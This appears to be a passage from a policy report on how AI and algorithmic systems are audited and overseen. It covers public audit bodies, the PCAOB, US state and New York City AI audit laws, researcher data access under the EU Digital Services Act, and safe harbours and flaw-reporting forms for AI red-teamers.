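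The audits also cover few of the systems in use. The court examines three algorithms in each yearly audit, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the court's own survey found 120 AI systems in regular use by the government and another 167 in trials. At three a year, auditing the 120 alone would take 40 years. The possibility of being audited may still have some effect on organisations that the court never visits, but I don't expect a one-in-40 chance each year to worry many managers.

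### The overseer of American accountants

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor had approved false accounts. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the private firms that audit listed companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains that the board inspects a firm every year if it audits at least 100 such companies, and at least every three years otherwise. The board re-examines a selection of the firm's audits and must publish a report on each inspection, more than 150 a year in total.

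A firm sees the draft and has 30 days to challenge it before the board. It can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator that oversees the board, to review the final version. The SEC can overturn a finding only if it was arbitrary and capricious, a hard test to meet.

The main figure in these reports is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the four largest firms together, it was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's share fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

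*Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports the board's own account that audit quality kept improving across a broad range of firms. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that inspectors have become more lenient, but acknowledges that this is speculation. With about 64 inspected audits at each firm, the post puts the odds of chance producing the latest drop in deficiency rates at 1 in 14,000. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the figure doesn't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient or the selection of audits changed.

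The SEC appoints and removes the PCAOB's members and approves its budget, according to Ho's *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates*. In 2025, the SEC's chair forced out the PCAOB's chair, and the SEC then replaced all but one of the members. The new chair is a retired Ernst & Young partner, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (2026).

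Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a fee, so it doesn't depend on Congress for money. But the SEC must approve its budget, and Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* reports a 9.4% cut, to $362.1 million, and a 52% cut in the chair's pay. Whoever approves an agency's budget can therefore control the agency, even when its money comes from fees.

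Outsiders can't answer the question because the law keeps drafts, challenges and SEC reviews confidential. If the board had to publish how many findings its staff proposed and how many it later removed, readers could at least see whether the drop in findings happened before or after the firms objected. An AI audit law could include this requirement from the start.

### California and Virginia begin licensing

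Three American states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois requires the largest developers to be audited, while the California and Virginia laws deal with the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the laws. The coalition supports them, and its staff testified for the California bills.

- California's SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will write standards for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that check AI developers.
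- California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who is not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to study how the state could license such bodies. Legislators may have a bill to consider in early 2027.

Registering auditors and setting standards for them does not show whether a particular auditor met those standards. Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified, but that did not ensure they audited properly. The PCAOB's most useful feature is that its staff inspect finished audits, and California will need something similar once its first audits are complete.

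The scope of the ban on unregistered auditors also depends on how the state defines an audit. A broad definition could cover a university group that tests a hiring tool without being asked, which legislators presumably did not intend.

### An office that only receives reports

Under California's SB 53, frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can report them too. The largest developers also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents. The office can't fine anyone, because only the attorney general can go to court for penalties.

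In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. So far California has done more to trust companies than to verify what they disclose, and Singer and colleagues accept that the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

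The weakness of this role is that a lack of reports is ambiguous. If the office hears of no incidents in a year, there may have been none, developers may have missed them, or the legal definition may have excluded them, as it did the break-in at Hugging Face.

New York City has the same problem with its own AI tools. City & State (2026) reports that a state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to declare which tools they use. The city answered that its latest yearly list contained a record number. That shows that agencies are declaring more tools, but not how many are missing from the list. The Dutch court did its own count and identified 433 systems that the government was using or had tested, of which only 5% were in the official register.

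### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023, but it can't find the employers that skip the audits.

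For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

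An audit that State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published in December 2025 found that the department handled complaints badly and reviewed compliance inaccurately. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's finding that enforcement was "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff re-checked 32 companies and found 17 potential cases of non-compliance where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate. If all 17 were violations, the department had caught about 6% of them. Some may turn out to be exempt, but the department's record would still look poor unless a great many were.

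The department had the most trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. So the employers that complied least were the hardest to catch. Complaints don't help much here, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them wouldn't know to complain about it.

A better law would require the companies that sell hiring tools to give the department a list of their customers. Employers wouldn't control this list, and the department could draw names from it at random and require each employer to produce either an audit or a signed explanation of why it is exempt.

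The case also shows the value of having a separate office check the overseeing agency's work. The city might have kept reporting near-perfect compliance if an office answering to different voters had not repeated its work.

### Whom the AI agencies answer to

The main US government body that tests advanced AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Its recent history is a good test of the eight points.

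In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who did not want to be named.

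The centre was already fragile. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about 3% of the PCAOB's.

A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult, and some observers think the move would bring the centre more attention and money by putting it closer to the president. Being near policymakers may well help a body that advises on policy, but it is a problem for one that reports on whether companies' models are safe, because the White House also wants those companies to succeed.

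Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but the centre no longer publishes, so outsiders could not tell if it had. Of the eight points, the duty to publish would have helped most here, followed by protection against dismissal.

The European and British bodies differ from CAISSI more in their powers than in their independence.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
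| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where it sits | Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
| Legal basis | No founding statute; a draft bill would supply one | No founding statute | The EU AI Act, which gives the powers to the Commission |
| Getting documents and models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | Can demand both from developers of general-purpose models |
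| Stopping a model | No power | No power | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Fines | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models date only from August 2026, so there is little record of how the AI Office uses them. A company can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice. The office lacks the Dutch court's independence because its head is a Commission official and the Commission also promotes European AI.

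The British institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget, which pays for expertise that companies may want to consult. Companies give it access only as long as they find it useful. A company that expected a damaging result could refuse access, and a minister could close the institute without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

### Private verifiers, state inspectors or promises

People who agree that someone should check the largest AI developers disagree about who should do it. Supporters of private verification bodies argue that the experts work outside government and that government salaries won't attract them. The Transparency Coalition adds that auditors stake their reputation on each opinion. Arthur Andersen, for example, collapsed along with Enron, whose accounts it audited.

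The example also counts against private verification, because fear for its reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts. Two decades later, even with government inspectors checking their work, the four largest firms still lacked enough evidence in about a quarter of the audits inspected in 2022 and 2023. Private verification seems workable only if someone re-checks the work.

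One argument for direct state inspection is that an inspector with legal powers doesn't need the company's goodwill and has no contract to lose. The Associated Press compares AI with cars, for which a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. But an agency with CAISSI's budget could not examine every frontier developer in depth, and CAISSI is also an example of how quickly politics can affect a small government office. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against the federal standards, and the car agency tests only a selection.

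Those who prefer voluntary commitments can point out that nobody yet knows what to require. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which doesn't take their side, acknowledges that tests that measure what they are meant to are very hard to build, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. A law written now could make companies spend years passing the wrong tests. Voluntary commitments also take effect quickly. The companies in the White House accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois will require it. But the administration has not said how it will monitor the accord, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes expensive.

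Members of Congress have proposed two of these approaches. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would establish state inspection. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day.

The other proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), is a discussion draft from June. It would have licensed private verifiers audit frontier developers and send the reports to a centre in the Commerce Department.

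The test in Illinois is whether a developer follows its own rules. The verifiers would also assess whether its safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a political judgement about how much danger the public should accept, and a private firm seems the wrong body to make it.

The centre's duties would include speeding up the adoption of AI as well as measuring its risks, and the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director. Unless the final law also limits the grounds for dismissal, it would not protect future directors from losing the job as one did in April.

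The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on developing AI models, which could displace the new rules in California and Illinois. But the draft defines a critical safety incident more broadly than those rules do. Its definition covers any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

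Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to start again.

The three approaches can be combined. In the invented state, the agency's 18,000 hours would be enough each year for three full audits of randomly chosen systems and 144 re-checks of private auditors' work. Each system would get a re-check about every two years, and inspectors would learn from the full audits what private firms tend to overlook. Voluntary commitments could cover questions that have no written standard yet. There are far fewer frontier developers to cover, and each audit takes much longer, so the agency should do a larger share of that work itself.

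## Opening the system to researchers, journalists and the people affected

The agency in the hypothetical state could fully audit only three of its 300 systems each year. Hired auditors cover more systems, but their contracts limit what they examine. Researchers, journalists and claimants choose their own questions and can publish the answers without the office's permission.

Claimants and the people who help them also notice harms that test plans leave out. Suppose a support worker in the invented city helps 30 disabled people file claims and puts the same phone number on every form. The system treats the shared number as a sign of organised fraud and flags all 30. An auditor who samples 750 of the month's 10,000 claims would probably draw two or three of these and see no connection, but the support worker would notice the pattern as soon as the letters arrived.

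In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deb Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability, argues that internal audits tend to focus on a system's intended users, such as a police department, rather than the communities the system may harm. She proposes that a US regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission use its legal powers to get data for certified outside auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that poorly designed assessments could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

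Outsiders also overlook some systems, because they tend to study those that are well known or easy to get data from. A large social network attracts far more of them than a city benefits office does.

### Half the posts were missing

Meta and TikTok run research interfaces that let approved researchers retrieve public posts in bulk. Academics who tested these interfaces found large gaps, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). The academics ran test accounts during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, and recorded every post that Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed sent to those accounts. They then requested the same posts through the research interfaces.

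| | Instagram | TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts that researchers could not retrieve | 49.35%, because the accounts had too few followers | 17.7% to 23.3% within weeks, and about twice that share for political posts |
| Data fields available for each post | 100 of 236 | 32 of 186 |

The missing fields included labels showing that a platform had moderated a post, reduced its reach or marked it as AI-generated. A researcher who relied on the interfaces would therefore learn more about how people use the platforms than about how the platforms treat their posts. Some of the TikTok posts had millions of views before they disappeared.

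The yearly audits that the DSA requires of large platforms are poorly suited to finding this. Bekavac and Palmieri write that the auditors have mostly done procedural checks. Such checks could confirm that a research interface exists and has an application form without revealing that half the posts are missing. X (formerly Twitter) received the only critical report in the first round of audits and then switched to a different auditor.

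The percentages depend on what the platforms showed the test accounts, and real users' feeds may contain more or fewer posts from small accounts. Meta could argue that someone with a few hundred followers doesn't expect to end up in a research database, but that is a better reason to hide names than to leave out posts that Instagram recommends to strangers. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the gap only because they had collected the posts independently.

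### Seven ways to get evidence

| Route | What an outsider can learn | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public register | Which systems exist, what they do and who is responsible | Organisations leave systems out or let entries go out of date |
| Research interface | Patterns across large numbers of posts or cases | The company decides what to include |
| Vetted access | Data that the company does not publish | Approval is slow and covers one project |
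| Data donated by users | What the system did to particular people | Donors may not be typical |
| Freedom-of-information request | Contracts, error rates and internal warnings | The laws mostly cover public bodies and allow exemptions |
| Complaints | Harms that nobody thought to test for | People who don't know about a system can't complain about it |
| Staff disclosures | What managers knew, and what staff really do | Staff may fear losing their jobs |

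People can't ask about a system they have never heard of, so the first step is a public register. The EU AI Act will require public authorities to register most of their high-risk systems in an EU database, although the police will register theirs in a section closed to the public. A legal duty may not be enough without checks on compliance, since few of the Dutch government's systems were in its national register.

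Donated data is better at showing that a fault exists than at showing how common it is. A single letter that gives a false reason proves that the office sends false reasons. But suppose 200 flagged claimants in the invented city give a reporter their letters, and 120 of them live in a neighbourhood that is home to 30% of claimants. In a random sample, a cluster that large would almost never occur by chance. If the reporter found most of the donors through an advice centre in that neighbourhood, however, the cluster is not evidence that the system flags people there more often.

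A freedom-of-information request works best when it names specific documents, such as the error statement, the register of known errors and the monthly counts of flags and accusations. The office's contract should require the developer to supply any of these that it holds, because the law probably doesn't apply to the developer directly.

Staff may know about faults that aren't documented. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. The invented office should also let staff report anonymously to the city's auditor, because someone with a complaint about the head of fraud checks needs a channel that doesn't lead back to that person. Confidentiality clauses should expressly allow these reports.

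### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to data from the large platforms and search engines that must have yearly audits. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two routes to this data in *Article 40 DSA* (2025).

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In effect | Since 2023 | Fully since October 2025 |
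| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its main EU base |
| Who qualifies | Anyone independent of commercial interests who discloses their funding and can protect the data | The same, but they must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days, which the regulator can extend if it gives reasons |

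On both routes, the research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Journalists can use the public-data route, but they can get non-public data only through a research organisation, which can be a civil society group that does scientific research.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms when regulators ask, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*.

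Access to non-public data has started slowly. In September 2025, 103 researchers told the Irish regulator in a survey that they expected to submit 602 requests within a year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 requests and were still assessing them, as the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports. The researchers who answered the survey may have been unusually keen to apply, but the process is also demanding, because they need a separate application for each platform and a new one for anyone who joins the team later.

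One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened and learned almost four months later that its application had failed, even though two members had taken part in an earlier data-access pilot (DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed*).

Coimisiún na Meán's guide also states that vetted researchers may not share the data with reviewers. This protects users, but anyone who wants to check a finding must apply for access themselves and perhaps wait another 16 weeks.

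### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches: the misleading blue checkmark for "verified" accounts, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and the failure to give researchers access to public data.

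X's failure to give researchers access to data accounted for €40 million of its fine. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the evidence in the full decision, which a committee of the US House of Representatives published in January. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had tried and failed to get data from X.

For five months after the public-data rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants but demanded answers from them within two weeks. X also steered rejected applicants towards a paid service, and equivalent data cost $5,000 a month.

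A low acceptance rate alone doesn't prove much, because many applicants might not have qualified. But X also rejected people for reasons the law doesn't allow, such as working outside the EU. The Commission decided that researchers using the public-data route don't need an institutional affiliation, and that X may not forbid eligible researchers from scraping public posts (collecting them automatically from the website).

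X then had to propose remedies. In July 2026, the Commission accepted a plan under which X will provide free access, process applications faster and remove the contractual ban on scraping. X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient because of its audit measures, as the European Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). In response, the Commission clarified several points that X must consider.

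Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and that X can still block scrapers by technical means even with the contractual ban lifted. They want the auditor to compare the data X supplies with what users see. An audit that only counted approved applications would miss the problem they found at Meta.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X, arguing that the Commission was overreaching, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Commission says it has plenty of evidence and will defend its position.

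### Safe harbour for good-faith testers

Anyone can query a popular chatbot, but testing one for dangerous or offensive answers can break the developer's terms of service. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do this responsibly. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two such promises and reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Co-author Reid Southen, an artist, repeatedly lost access to Midjourney after investigating whether its images plagiarised existing work.

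Under the legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue good-faith researchers for breaking its terms, getting round its technical protections or accessing its computers without authorisation. Under the technical safe harbour, it makes reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and offers a transparent appeal if it does. In return, researchers stay within the agreed scope, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. If they agree to keep details confidential, they usually do so for 90 days.

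In March 2024, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours that covered only traditional security research, and both reserved the final decision on what counted as good faith. A company that keeps that decision for itself can easily break its promise when a finding embarrasses it. OpenAI had gone furthest of the companies mentioned here. After reading a draft of the proposal, it added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour, although the exact scope was unclear. Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbour.

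A company's promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution. A tester who uses an image generator to produce illegal images may commit a crime whatever the purpose, and someone who tests the benefits office's system by filing a false claim could face fraud charges. The office should let registered testers use a separate copy of the system instead.

### Reporting a flaw

A tester who finds a flaw has to work out whom to tell, and the same attack often works on several companies' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposed coordination centres that would receive reports on a standard form and pass them on by subject. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with the name of one of its models, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity.

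In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and then built a form of this kind. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. The number of fields ranged from seven on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form from the research organisation MITRE. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects the competitors' systems too.

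A person reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI provides instructions for contacting the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the person completes at least six fields and can fill in up to 30, including the steps that reproduce the flaw.

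The software then suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, a security centre or a public database of AI incidents. The person making the report chooses among them or downloads the report and sends it themselves. The software does not file reports directly with regulators.

Reporters can also state whether and when they plan to publish. The usual 90-day wait is appropriate for a trick that disables a model's safeguards, because publishing it early would help attackers before the developer could fix it. It is too long for the benefits office, which a reporter should give only days to respond. The southern branch wrongly accuses about 100 people a month, so waiting 90 days would mean about 300 more false accusations, and publishing that fact would not help attackers.

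OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their systems to it. But a developer that receives a report in a standard format is not obliged to fix anything. Longpre and colleagues have tried prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Misuse, privacy, secrets and poor reports

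Companies worry that attackers will pose as researchers. Under the 2024 safe-harbour proposal, protection would depend on what people did, judged afterwards, so anyone who caused harm could not claim it. This works well for lawsuits, which come afterwards anyway. It is less convincing for access to a model with weaker safeguards, because a later judgement can't take back instructions for a weapon. The proposal's other idea suits that kind of access better. Universities or non-profits would approve researchers in advance, and the company could trace each query to the institution responsible.

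Privacy is the most serious concern about platform data. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* notes that universities anywhere can apply under Article 40(4), so personal data could go to countries with weak protection. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X already sold equivalent data to anyone who paid, which shows that X's argument is inconsistent but not that the data is harmless to users. A better reply is that the regulator can require researchers to work on a secure system from which they can't remove the data. Amsterdam's welfare office did something similar when it ran the journalists' code itself and returned only totals.

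Under the DSA, a platform that thinks a request for non-public data would expose trade secrets or other confidential information, or weaken its security, has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request and must give its reasons. Many questions don't involve secrets. For example, an outsider can find out how often the benefits office accuses honest people without seeing the developer's code.

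Large numbers of poor reports would take up a lot of staff time. At 15 minutes each, 200 reports a month would take 50 hours to read. Security researchers consulted for FLARE-AI warned that near-identical reports could overwhelm recipients, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. A short set of required fields would also filter out reports too vague to act on. But the office should count duplicates before merging them. If 40 claimants separately report that letters went to their old addresses, the office has to contact at least 40 people, even though there is only one fault to fix.

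### A minimum for any deployer

Even a small office could make these five commitments without waiting for a new law.

| Commitment | The office's version (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| A public entry for the system | The city's website gives the system's purpose, developer, version, error rates and latest audit. The office updates the entry within ten working days of any change |
| A contact | Claimants, researchers and staff can all write to one address, anonymously if they wish. The city's auditor receives a copy of every message |
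| A deadline for replies | The office acknowledges each report within three working days and gives a full answer within 20 |
| A promise not to sue | The office takes no legal action against testers who act in good faith, avoid other people's data and report what they find. The city's auditor, not the office, decides disputes about good faith |
| Published outcomes | Every three months, the office publishes the number of reports, the faults it confirmed, the fixes it made and the number of people it compensated. It gives a reason for each type of report it rejected |
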